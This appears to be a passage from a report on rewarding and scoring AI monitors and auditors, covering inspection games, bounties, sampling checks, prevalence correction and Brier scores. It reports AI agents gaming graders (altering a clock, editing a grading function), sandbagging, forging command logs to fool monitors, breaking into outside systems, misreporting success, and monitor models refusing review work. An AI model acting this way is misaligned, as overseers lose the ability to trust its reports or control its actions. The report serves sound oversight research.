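If the auditor checks a share p of the tasks and earns b per catch, its average payoff per task is

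p(1 − p)b − p − 9(1 − p)

The auditor catches a violation on a share p(1 − p) of tasks. The table shows the auditor's most profitable choice for four different catch rewards.

| Catch reward | Tasks checked | Tasks with a violation | Tasks with a caught violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| 100 | 54% | 46% | 25% |

Without a reward, the auditor checks everything to avoid the damage. With a reward of 20, each caught violation leaves it 11 better off even after it takes the blame, so it checks less and lets more violations happen. An employer offering this reward would see catches rise and might think the scheme was working.

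The crucial assumption is that the auditor accounts for its own effect on the agents. In the basic inspection game, the auditor treats the violation rate as something it can't change, so a higher reward makes checking more attractive. The solver then has to comply more often before checking stops being worthwhile for the auditor.

Letting the auditor move first doesn't by itself reverse the result in this example. If the auditor loses nothing from violations, raising the catch reward from 10 to 20 increases the share of tasks it checks only slightly, from 45% to 47.5%. It never checks more than half, because additional checks would prevent so many violations that its income would fall. Rewards therefore increase misconduct here only when the auditor has another reason to prevent it.

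*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper by Berno Buechel and Gerd Muehlheusser, develops a related argument by the economist Mitchell Polinsky. If enforcers earn money for each detection, an authority may be unable to get them to monitor intensively because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their revenue.

The right assumption for an AI monitor depends on how the company trains it or pays for it. If the company rewards a model for each catch while keeping the monitored agents unchanged, the model cannot learn that checking less today would bring more violations tomorrow, so the basic inspection game is the better guide. A firm that sells monitoring and charges per catch can foresee that well-behaved agents will reduce its income, so Andreozzi's version is closer.

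### Paying auditors who have nothing to catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, study the same problem in a market for AI auditors. They warn governments against paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour, although they acknowledge that this looks efficient because the government pays only for results.

In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Investing costs 1 and gives the auditor a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while an auditor that doesn't invest detects nothing. The AI company sees the auditor's choice and then decides whether to develop its system safely. The government can't observe the auditor's quality directly.

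Suppose an AI company behaves safely only when it faces a good auditor. The table shows what an auditor earns if the government pays 1.2 in one of two ways.

| Payment scheme | Auditor invests | Auditor doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for every audit, returned after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

When auditors earn a bounty for catching unsafe behavior, a good auditor deters the company from behaving unsafely and therefore finds nothing to report. Without a bounty to cover the cost of its investment, the auditor stops investing, and the company becomes unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help because a good auditor still has nothing to catch. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, bounties had almost no effect on safety.

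When the government pays for every audit and takes the money back if the auditor misses a violation, a good auditor can profit even if the company has done nothing wrong. In the simulations, this led many auditors to invest and many companies to become safer. Adding a bounty weakened this effect.

However, reclaiming money after a miss works like a fine for misses, and the bank and Amazon examples show what can happen when false reports carry no penalty. Bova and colleagues' model doesn't let auditors falsely accuse safe companies, so it can't show whether their scheme would lead to such accusations. They warn that bounties may tempt auditors to fake or exaggerate findings, especially when companies are trying hard to be safe. In practice, their scheme would also need a penalty for false findings.

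The scheme would also need a government that can discover misses independently, since auditors keep their payment if a miss goes undiscovered. Even in a working scheme, if payments are very high, auditors keep slowing companies down when the risks are too small to justify it.

Bova and colleagues treat bug bounties differently. A company that runs a bounty usually wants to find its own flaws and isn't punished when someone reports them, so it has little reason to change its behaviour depending on who is looking. They still don't consider bug bounties a substitute for audits, which have to examine a whole system and show whether it meets a standard.

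### What a falling number of detections means

Suppose an AI company increases its auditing, and the number of violations it detects falls from 400 to 200. Agents may be behaving better, or the auditors may be missing more. The table gives three possible explanations, assuming the auditors originally caught 80% of 500 violations.

| Situation after the change | Violations | Catch rate | Detected |
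|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations, same catch rate | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Somewhat fewer violations, lower catch rate | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Same violations, much lower catch rate | 500 | 40% | 200 |

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, shows why the middle case is plausible. In its model, an agent decides whether to break a rule and how hard to try to hide the violation. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rule hide it more carefully, so the share of them that is caught can fall even as misconduct becomes less common. These agents can also do more harm to outsiders.

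A steady number of detections can be just as misleading. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, point out that an authority can see the same number under several levels of monitoring. If the violation rate falls with more checking, as it did in the auditor example, a monitor that checks 20% of 1,000 tasks catches 160 of 800 violations, and one that checks 80% catches 160 of 200. A bonus per catch would pay both the same, although four times as many violations occur under the first.

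Gans and Holden also work out when occasional random audits can deter every agent. The evidence of a violation has to survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty has to be larger than the loss of the reward for the task. If an agent loses little by destroying the evidence, no penalty or audit rate will deter it. The company then has to protect the evidence better or make violations less attractive, for example by giving an agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately.

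They apply these conditions to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst punishment the agents expected was losing credit for the task. An agent that couldn't solve a task legitimately therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat, and more frequent audits with the same penalty would not have changed that.

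## How can one tell whether a flag count is inflated?

If the number of flags doubles after an employer introduces a bonus, the employer can't tell from the total whether the monitor has become better at finding violations or just flags more readily. To find out, someone has to compare a sample of the monitor's decisions with a more reliable judgement. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from least to most expensive.

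| Check | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review of random flags | Precision | Violations the monitor didn't flag |
| Review of random unflagged items | Misses | Rare violations, unless the sample is very large |
| Planted violations and planted clean items | Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Kinds of violation the tester didn't think of |
| A second monitor with no stake in the count | Disagreements worth investigating | Mistakes that both monitors make |
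| The same monitor before and after a change of reward | Whether the reward changed its flagging | Changes in how the monitored agents behave |

### Re-reviewing a random sample of flags

In the example of 100,000 transcripts, 29% of the flags under the strict threshold are real violations. A random sample of 200 of those flags would contain about 57 real violations, and usually between 45 and 70, which would put the estimated precision between about 22% and 35%. A sample of the same size under the loose threshold would contain about nine. Reviewing each sample takes about 33 hours at ten minutes a flag, and samples of this size are enough to tell the two thresholds apart. Amazon eventually reviewed all of its 1.1 million flags, but a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about four real matches, which would have been enough to expose the problem.

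The review should be blind, meaning that the reviewer doesn't know what the monitor decided. A reviewer who knows that the monitor flagged every item may expect to find something wrong with each one, so the employer should mix in unflagged items and remove the monitor's explanations. This kind of independent second review is called a back-check, and an employer can also use the results to set an auditor's pay.

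The sample also has to be random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of people who abuse chatbots, gives an example of the error a non-random sample can cause. One of its authors re-read the first 22 messages in a list that only an automatic moderation tool had flagged, and confirmed that five (22.7%) were directed at the chatbot. The rate in the full sample was only 8.1%, because those 22 messages happened to include five of its seven real cases. An employer who checks only the first page of a list sorted by suspicion will overestimate precision in the same way.

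Precision doesn't expose padding, so the reviewer should also group findings that concern the same violation and grade how serious each violation is.

### Why the latest flags matter most

A monitor's overall precision can look acceptable even when few of its additional flags are real. Suppose a monitor raises 500 flags a month, of which 400 are real. After its owner introduces a bonus, it raises 600, of which 405 are real. Many employers would accept the drop in precision from 80% to 67.5%, but only five of the 100 added flags are real.

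In the 100,000-transcript example, only 75 of the 9,030 flags that the loose threshold adds are real, or 0.8%. If the monitor reviews similar traffic before and after the change, the employer can work out the precision of the added flags from two ordinary re-reviews:

(real flags after − real flags before) / (all flags after − all flags before)

This subtraction magnifies sampling errors, so sampling the added flags directly is better where possible. When a monitor gives each item a suspicion score, the tester can sample items that scored between the old and new thresholds. A random 200 of the 9,030 would contain one or two real violations. Human auditors don't usually give scores, but an employer can ask them to rank their findings by certainty, then check the least certain ones itself.

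The flags added by lowering the threshold for suspicion may be worth little. In a study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors read transcripts of AI safety research for 90 minutes and estimated the chance that each contained sabotage. Flagging every transcript given at least a 54% chance would have caught 51% of the sabotage and falsely flagged 31% of the harmless transcripts. Lowering the threshold to 30% would have raised the catch rate to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 73%.

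The lower threshold therefore adds 31 percentage points to the catch rate and 42 to the false alarm rate. In a set where half the transcripts contain sabotage, 62% of the flags above the higher threshold would be right, but only 42% of the added ones. Picking transcripts at random would do slightly better, at 50%. The estimates are rough, so the added flags may have been no worse than chance, but there is little sign that they were better.

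### How many unflagged items does one have to read?

A monitor that flags one obvious violation a year and nothing else has perfect precision. To find out what it misses, someone has to read items it didn't flag, which takes much longer than checking its flags because violations are rare among those items.

Under the strict threshold, the monitor leaves 98,605 transcripts unflagged, and 100 of those are violations, or about one in 986. A reviewer who reads 200 of them at random has an 82% chance of finding nothing. If a share r of the items are violations, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

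ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), or roughly 3 / r

For a rate of one in 986, that means reviewing about 2,950 transcripts, which would take one person 12 weeks at ten minutes each. Finding a single miss would still give only a vague idea of how many misses there are.

By the same formula, if a reviewer reads 1,000 random items and finds no violation, the true share is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean 300 violations in 100,000 transcripts. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 when it checked the model's dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance. A model graded the sample, so the result also depends on what that grader could recognise.

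Some violations are too rare for random sampling to be practical. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 141,000 randomly chosen tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. Two of the three organisations hadn't known about the break-ins, so waiting for victims to complain would have missed those cases.

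Human reviewers also miss violations. The blogger Voss cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, published in *Nature* in 2005, in which observers missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare. A reviewer who missed 30% of violations would need to read about 4,200 transcripts instead of 2,950. Mixing flagged items and planted violations into the pile makes violations less rare, and the planted ones show how many the reviewer misses.

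Choosing the sample well saves more time than hiring better reviewers. Of the 100 violations that the strict threshold misses, 75 are among the 9,030 transcripts just below it. A tester who samples only from those needs to read about 360 for a 95% chance of finding a miss. The other 25 are scattered among almost 90,000 transcripts that the monitor rates as harmless, where the same chance would require reading about 10,700.

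Ignoring that larger group would be a mistake, because monitors can be confidently wrong. In one of METR's tests, an agent told to speed up a program instead changed the clock, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised the agent's legitimate improvements. METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, which leaves few borderline items to sample.

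A small pilot can show whether the next sample should come from the flagged records, the unflagged records or both. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a blind re-reading of 350 LinkedIn records that a Qwen model had labelled. The re-reading found 62 misses and eight false positives, so under the paper's method the next sample should come from the unflagged records. With a different labelling rule, there were 28 misses and 12 false positives, so the next sample should include both groups. But a pilot can be too small to show this. In a simulation where false positives caused most of the error, 400 records were not enough to reveal it, but 1,500 were.

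### Where to get violations and clean items

Testers can measure both the false-positive and false-negative rates without a long search by planting cases. They need items whose status is certain, though, and clean ones can be as hard to find as violations.

One way to tell is to test the detector on items that can't contain the violation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two AI-text detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT. The detectors flagged very few of these essays, and almost all of those flags had to be false alarms. The researchers couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI. An AI company could similarly test a monitor that looks for agents copying files to outside servers by running it on agents that had no network connection.

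The clean items should also resemble the material the monitor ordinarily reviews. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false alarms clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector was reacting to page templates instead of the text. A test set without those templates would have made the detector look more accurate than it was.

Labeling mistakes also distort the result. If some items labeled clean are really violations, a monitor that correctly flags them will seem to be raising false alarms.

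### METR's labelled transcripts

METR had begun using AI monitors to look for cheating in its tests of AI models but had no reliable examples to check them against. In October 2025, it released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these and confirmed that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some unwanted behaviour. METR presumed the remaining 8,229 were harmless and estimated that about 6% of those labels were wrong. It reported its monitors' results only on the reviewed transcripts.

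MALT mainly covers two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method the task doesn't allow. METR found 103 natural examples by searching for odd scores and suspicious words. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR found no natural examples of the most serious kinds, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or refuse tasks without getting caught.

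The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the planted cases too easy to detect. METR used another model to remove those mentions and edited the harmless transcripts the same way, so that a monitor couldn't identify the planted cases by signs of editing.

Each monitor scored transcripts from 0 to 10. METR then compared catch rates at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during a typical evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, but they missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR had found by other means.

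These rates probably overstate what the monitors would catch in practice. About nine in ten of the violations in the reviewed set came from prompted models, and METR says many of those were obvious. A model could hide its ability by behaving like a weaker model, and its transcript might contain nothing unusual.

### Hall and Thompson's rerun with newer models

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two of the models METR had used. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor recognised, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass.

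Sandbagging detection had therefore barely improved in a year. Some of the apparent gain on reward hacking may come from differences between the two tests. OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a catch rate of 98% for GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor the year before.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have gotten the models to do it, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A monitor that refuses to review a transcript doesn't flag it, so a tester should count refusals separately. Otherwise, a company could mistake refusals for evidence that its agents were behaving well.

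Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch every real problem produces more false alarms. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, but this figure is second-hand, and any such ratio holds at only one prevalence of violations. The table shows how the ratio changes with prevalence for a monitor that catches 98% of violations and flags 5% of harmless transcripts.

| Prevalence | Real catches per 100,000 transcripts | False alarms per 100,000 transcripts | False alarms per real catch |
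|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 0.5 |
| 3.3% | 3,234 | 4,835 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 490 | 4,975 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 51 |

OpenTools' ratio corresponds to a prevalence of about 3.3% at these error rates. Some real misbehaviour is almost that common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. For rarer misconduct, the same monitor would send its reviewers mostly false alarms.

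Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when a company has to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A company that wants only an estimate can leave most flags unread if it knows the monitor's error rates well enough to correct for them.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The standard way to correct for those errors is a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen correction. A flag is either a caught violation or a false alarm, so

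flag rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 100,000-transcript example, the strict threshold flags 1.395% of transcripts and the loose one flags 10.425%, but the correction gives the same prevalence for both.

| Threshold | Calculation | Estimated prevalence |
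|---|---|---|
| Strict | (1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) | 0.5% |
| Loose | (10.425% − 10%) / (95% − 10%) | 0.5% |

An employer who applied it would see that misconduct hadn't changed, even though flags had risen more than sevenfold.

The correction needs a very accurate false-alarm rate. If a tester puts the strict monitor's false-alarm rate at 0.8% instead of 1%, the estimated prevalence rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. If the tester puts it at 1.4%, the estimate falls below zero. The same proportional error has a larger effect at the looser threshold, where a false-alarm rate of 8% instead of 10% would give an estimated prevalence of 2.8%. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 clean items.

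An error in the catch rate usually distorts the estimate less. In the study of web content, removing one group of test examples lowered a detector's measured catch rate from 89.9% to 72.5%. Keeping them would have made the estimated amount of AI text about 20% too low. The supposedly clean pages probably also contained some AI text, which raised the measured false-alarm rate and lowered the estimate further.

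Hall and Thompson's conclusion about prevalence therefore needs a qualification. MALT contains 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts, so a measured false-alarm rate of 5% could plausibly mean a true rate between 3.7% and 6.3%. The table shows the correction's result at each end of that range for a monitor whose true false-alarm rate is 5% and true catch rate is 87%.

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Estimate assuming 3.7% false alarms | Estimate assuming 6.3% false alarms |
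|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| 2% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 2.1% | Below zero |

The estimate is good when one transcript in five contains misconduct and nearly useless when one in 200 does. A company could improve the estimate by testing the monitor on many more clean transcripts or using a stricter threshold.

The correction is more reliable for measuring a change. If prevalence falls from 2% one month to 1% the next and the monitor stays the same, its flag rate falls from 6.64% to 5.82%. The estimated drop is about one percentage point whichever false-alarm rate the tester assumes, because an error in that rate affects both months equally. This works only if the monitor's real error rates haven't changed, and a new bonus for flags is likely to change them.

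Re-reviewing flags avoids most of the problem. If a reviewer has measured precision, then

prevalence = flag rate × precision / catch rate

If the catch rate is known, the 200 re-reviewed flags from earlier would put the estimate for the strict threshold between about 0.4% and 0.6%. The tester no longer needs to know the false-alarm rate, so 33 hours of reading replaces a test on thousands of clean items.

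### Do planted attacks reach a human reviewer?

A planted attack can also show whether anyone would act on a flag. GovAI finds that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach human review. Later filters can discard a transcript that an earlier monitor flagged, so the published figure measures only the first step.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human, the share of those attacks that the human escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. The hypothetical example below follows 1,000 attacks through a monitoring system.

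| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the session | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 90% | 720 |
| Later filters send it to a human | 30% | 216 |
| The human escalates it | 80% | 173 |

A company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, although its staff would respond to only about 17% of them.

Many flagged attacks may never reach a human reviewer. People at Anthropic read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, according to figures from Pistillo and colleagues. The filters are meant to pick out the most serious transcripts, so a planted attack should have a much better chance of being read than that. Outsiders can't tell how much better until Anthropic publishes the second figure on GovAI's list.

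### A second monitor with no stake in the count

When people have too little time to review a large sample, a second monitor can narrow down what they need to read. The employer runs both monitors on the same items and has people read a sample of the items on which the two disagree. The second monitor's owner should earn the same whether that monitor confirms or contradicts the first.

If the two monitors make independent mistakes, their overlap also gives an estimate of how many violations both have missed. Suppose the first monitor finds 400 real violations and the second finds 300, of which 240 are on both lists. The first has found 80% of the second's violations, so it has probably found about 80% of all violations, which puts the total at about 500. The two lists together contain 460, so both monitors have missed about 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking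 the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

But AI monitors often miss the same violations, which makes the estimate too low. If both overlook well-hidden violations and 280 of the second monitor's 300 detections are on the first monitor's list, the estimated total falls to about 430. The employer would then overestimate the first monitor's catch rate.

A second model may also accept the agent's account too readily. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the analysis models in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Hall and Thompson plan to test whether models also judge other models from the same company more leniently. Until there is evidence on that, a model from a different developer is the safer choice.

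Outside evaluators can find problems that no comparison of monitors would reveal. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Those actions would not have been in any sample, flagged or unflagged. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

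Evaluators can have no stake in the count and still not be fully independent. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which the company had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose anything OpenAI removed, although they expect more transparency in future reviews.

### Comparing the monitor before and after a change of reward

None of the checks so far shows whether the reward caused the extra flags. A monitor may have low precision because of its reward, its prompt or a lack of skill. To test whether the reward is the cause, the operator has to change it and keep everything else the same.

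Inflation is fairly easy to detect in an AI monitor's flag count. The developer keeps the version from before the new reward and runs both versions on the same stored transcripts, so any difference in the flags comes from the monitors. A reviewer can then read a random sample of the items that only the new version flagged to measure the precision of the added flags directly. To attribute the difference to the reward, the developer should also compare the new version with one that received the same amount of extra training under the old reward.

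Human reviewers can't forget what they have already read, so an employer needs two groups. It could offer the bonus to a random half of the reviewers and give both halves items from the same pool. If the bonus group flags twice as many items as the other group but confirms hardly any more violations, the bonus has mostly produced false alarms. Comparing one month with the next is simpler but less reliable, because the mix of items may have changed.

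Stored transcripts can't show how the monitored agents will respond to the new monitor. Gans and Holden argue that oversight changes the evidence it relies on, citing an example from the Hugging Face incident. Some of OpenAI's agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and developed ways to make a command log appear to show different actions from the ones they had taken. A monitor that did well on older, accurate logs could fail on these, and so could a human who re-reviewed them. The tester therefore needs new planted cases that include altered records, and a copy of the logs that the agents can't edit.

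## How should monitors and auditors be scored instead?

Back-checks, planted cases and samples of unflagged items can expose an inflated count, and an employer can also use them to decide what a monitor earns. Most schemes below depend on someone finding out the truth about at least some items.

### Charging for false flags

The simplest remedy is to deduct something for each false flag. The employer can work out how much from its own costs. Take the earlier case in which catching a violation is worth $50 to the employer and clearing a false flag costs $2. If the bounty is $10, a fifth of $50, the charge should be a fifth of $2, or 40 cents. The monitor then gains and loses a fifth of what the employer does, so both of them have the same threshold, about 3.8%. In general,

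charge = bounty × cost of clearing a false flag / value of a catch

The charge should be lower if flagging takes the monitor effort. If each flag takes 10 cents of effort, the monitor bears that whole cost for a fifth of the benefit, and a 40-cent charge raises its threshold to 4.8%. A charge of about 30 cents keeps the threshold at 3.8%. For violations worth $1,000, any charge is too high, because the effort alone puts the threshold at 1% when the employer would want 0.2%. The employer should instead pay the monitor about 8 cents for every flag, on top of the bounty.

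If the charge is too high, monitors withhold true reports. With the earlier $10 bounty and $10 charge, a monitor would not flag a 30% chance that an agent is copying a company's model to an outside server. If a catch is worth $1,000, flagging it would have gained the employer about $299 on average. The employer sees only fewer flags and higher precision, which look like improvements. In the inspection game, a higher charge also allowed misconduct to grow.

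Mistakes by the checker make this worse. If the checker wrongly rejects 40% of true reports, any charge above $14.75 makes reporting unprofitable even when the monitor is certain of a violation.

### Clawbacks and deposits

A clawback takes back the payment for a finding that later turns out to be false. As with Medicare's auditors, it cancels the reward without adding a penalty, so it works best alongside a charge for false findings. It is most useful when checking a finding takes months, for example when an auditor suspects that an agent has weakened a long safety experiment.

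A deposit is a charge that the employer collects in advance, which matters when a reporter can disappear and return under a new account, as curl's banned reporters did. A reader of Stenberg's blog suggested a small fee that the project would return, along with the bounty, if the bug was real. Cohen, whose company had spent a lot of engineering time on worthless AI-written reports, suggests a deposit of about $100 in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*.

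A deposit of that size would have raised the success rate that curl's reporters needed to break even. With an average bounty of $1,220 and a cost of $1 to produce each report, a reporter who forfeits $100 for each rejection must succeed about 7.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% without a deposit. Someone who succeeds one time in 30 would lose an average of about $57 per report.

The same rule would put off a skilled researcher with a 5% chance of being right about a serious flaw. Cohen would refund the deposit for any report that was "at all earnest", even if it was mistaken. The project would then have to judge sincerity as well as accuracy, which Cohen expects to cause arguments. If they became too frequent, he would replace the deposit with a fee refundable only at the project's discretion.

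Deposits also give projects a reason to reject good reports. Cohen points out that swindlers could advertise bounties on fake software full of holes and keep the deposits. One of his readers proposes giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove that motive if the project handed them over.

Another comment on Cohen's post describes a rule at Sherlock, a platform for security contests that pays researchers only if they have at least two valid bugs and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. A researcher with one serious finding would earn nothing, while one with ten valid findings could add 39 false ones without losing any money.

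### How a bug-finding contest charged for errors

DARPA, a US military research agency, included a charge for inaccuracy in its AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC. Seven AI systems reached the final, where they looked for security flaws in open-source software and wrote patches to repair them. The organisers had written most of the 63 known flaws themselves. The rules published by AIxCC (2025) multiply a system's points on each challenge by

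1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that are accurate. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy and to remove any benefit from brute-force guessing.

| Accurate submissions | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

The first few mistakes barely lower a system's score. Suppose a system has earned 20 points on a challenge from four submissions, all accurate, and is considering a doubtful patch worth five points. A wrong patch would lose it 0.03 points, so the patch is worth submitting if it has more than a 0.6% chance of being right. If the system had already made four mistakes, the patch would need about an 11% chance. A system with no points on a challenge loses nothing by guessing, because the penalty only removes a fraction of the points it already has.

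*SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, shows that a system could do well despite many errors. The systems that finished third and fourth had patch accuracies of 31.7% and 23.3%, compared with 83.8% and 79.2% for the top two. Their bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and they didn't lose points elsewhere because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately. *SoK* suggests that the two systems may have generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates, so the results aren't evidence of deliberate guessing, but they do show that the penalty was too weak to prevent large numbers of bad patches. The organisers had chosen a mild penalty partly because they wanted teams to experiment.

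They were stricter about bundles, in which a system linked a patch to the flaw it repaired or to an outside report of that flaw. A correct bundle could earn up to seven points, and an incorrect one lost points. The systems got 91 of 99 bundles right. The larger penalty may have made the systems more careful, but the task was also easier, because most systems linked each patch to the same evidence they had used to build it.

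### Scoring within a fixed budget

A tester can fix the false-alarm rate, as METR did at 5%, so that a monitor doesn't score better just by flagging more transcripts. If a monitor gives every transcript a higher suspicion score, the tester raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 5% again. The monitor can then improve its result only by ranking violations above harmless transcripts more often.

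Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate requires confirmed harmless items and monitors that give graded scores. Suppose a monitor gives 8% of harmless transcripts a score of 10 and the rest a score of 0. No threshold produces a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the tester can't fairly compare this monitor with others set to that rate.

A company can also fix the number of reviews. If its staff can read 50 transcripts a week, the monitor can rank all 100,000 transcripts, and the company can reward it for each violation in the top 50. If the monitor gives every transcript the same score, the company has to choose 50 at random, and the weekly sample would contain a violation only about once a month. The monitor also gains nothing by reporting only a few near-certain cases, because staff read 50 transcripts regardless.

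If a monitor is paid the same amount for every violation, it will rank transcripts by how likely they are to contain one and ignore seriousness. It would put a 95% chance of a formatting breach worth $50 above a 10% chance of sabotage worth $1,000, although the second is worth more to check ($100 on average, against $47.50). Paying in proportion to the value of each violation corrects this. A fixed budget also hides growth in misconduct, because once the top 50 transcripts all contain violations, the monitor earns the same whether there are 50 violations or 5,000.

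*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a looser budget for AI systems that investigate security incidents. The budget is the maximum number of claims to evaluate, and a system loses one point for each full budget's worth of claims it submits beyond twice that number. With a budget of ten, a system could submit 29 claims without losing a point for volume.

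The same design discourages padding by deducting a point for each wrong claim and half a point for each duplicate. It caps the deduction for wrong claims at 20% of the marks available, which protects a mostly good investigation from one run of errors. But on a question worth 20 points, four wrong claims reach the cap, and any more carry no further penalty.

### The Brier score

An employer can have the monitor give the probability that an item is a violation instead of a yes or no. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless item. Lower scores are better. A monitor that gives a probability of 90% scores 0.81 if the item is harmless and 0.01 if it is a violation.

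Suppose the monitor believes that an item has a 5% chance of being a violation. If it reports 5%, its expected score is

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

If it reports 90% to make the item look alarming, its expected score is

0.05 × 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.90² = 0.77

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score when the true belief is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
| 10% | 0.0500 |
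| 50% | 0.2500 |
| 90% | 0.7700 |

For a true belief p and a reported probability q, the expected score works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The monitor's report can't change the first part. The second part is zero when the monitor reports its true belief and positive otherwise, so exaggeration and understatement both make the score worse. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting an honest probability gives the best expected score. The employer can then apply its own threshold to the probabilities, for example 3.8% for minor violations and 0.2% for serious ones, without changing the monitor's pay.

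Damani, Puri and colleagues applied this idea to question answering by adding a Brier penalty to the usual reward for right answers. They report that training brought the models' stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy without making them less accurate. Their questions had known answers, which most real transcripts lack.

The employer has to choose which items to score without looking at the monitor's reports. If it checks only items with high reported probabilities, the monitor can avoid a bad score by reporting 0%, just as the models in Zhang and colleagues' work avoided checks by hiding factors.

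### Why a monitor that never looks can score well

When violations are rare, a monitor can get an excellent Brier score without reading any transcripts. If 0.5% of transcripts contain a violation and the monitor always gives a probability of 0.5%, its average score is about 0.005, very close to the perfect score of 0.

Security contests have had a similar problem. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor in an earlier DARPA contest who claimed to have simulated an entry that did nothing and found that it would have finished third.

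Comparing each monitor with this baseline makes the problem visible. The improvement on the baseline is

1 − monitor's score / baseline score

The table applies this to the strict monitor from earlier, which catches 80% of violations and falsely flags 1% of harmless transcripts. About 29% of the transcripts it flags contain violations, as do about 0.1% of those it doesn't flag, so its honest reports would be 29% and 0.1%.

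| Monitor | Average Brier score | Improvement on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 100% |
| Strict monitor, honest probabilities | 0.0039 | 23% |
| Always answers 0.5% | 0.0050 | 0% |
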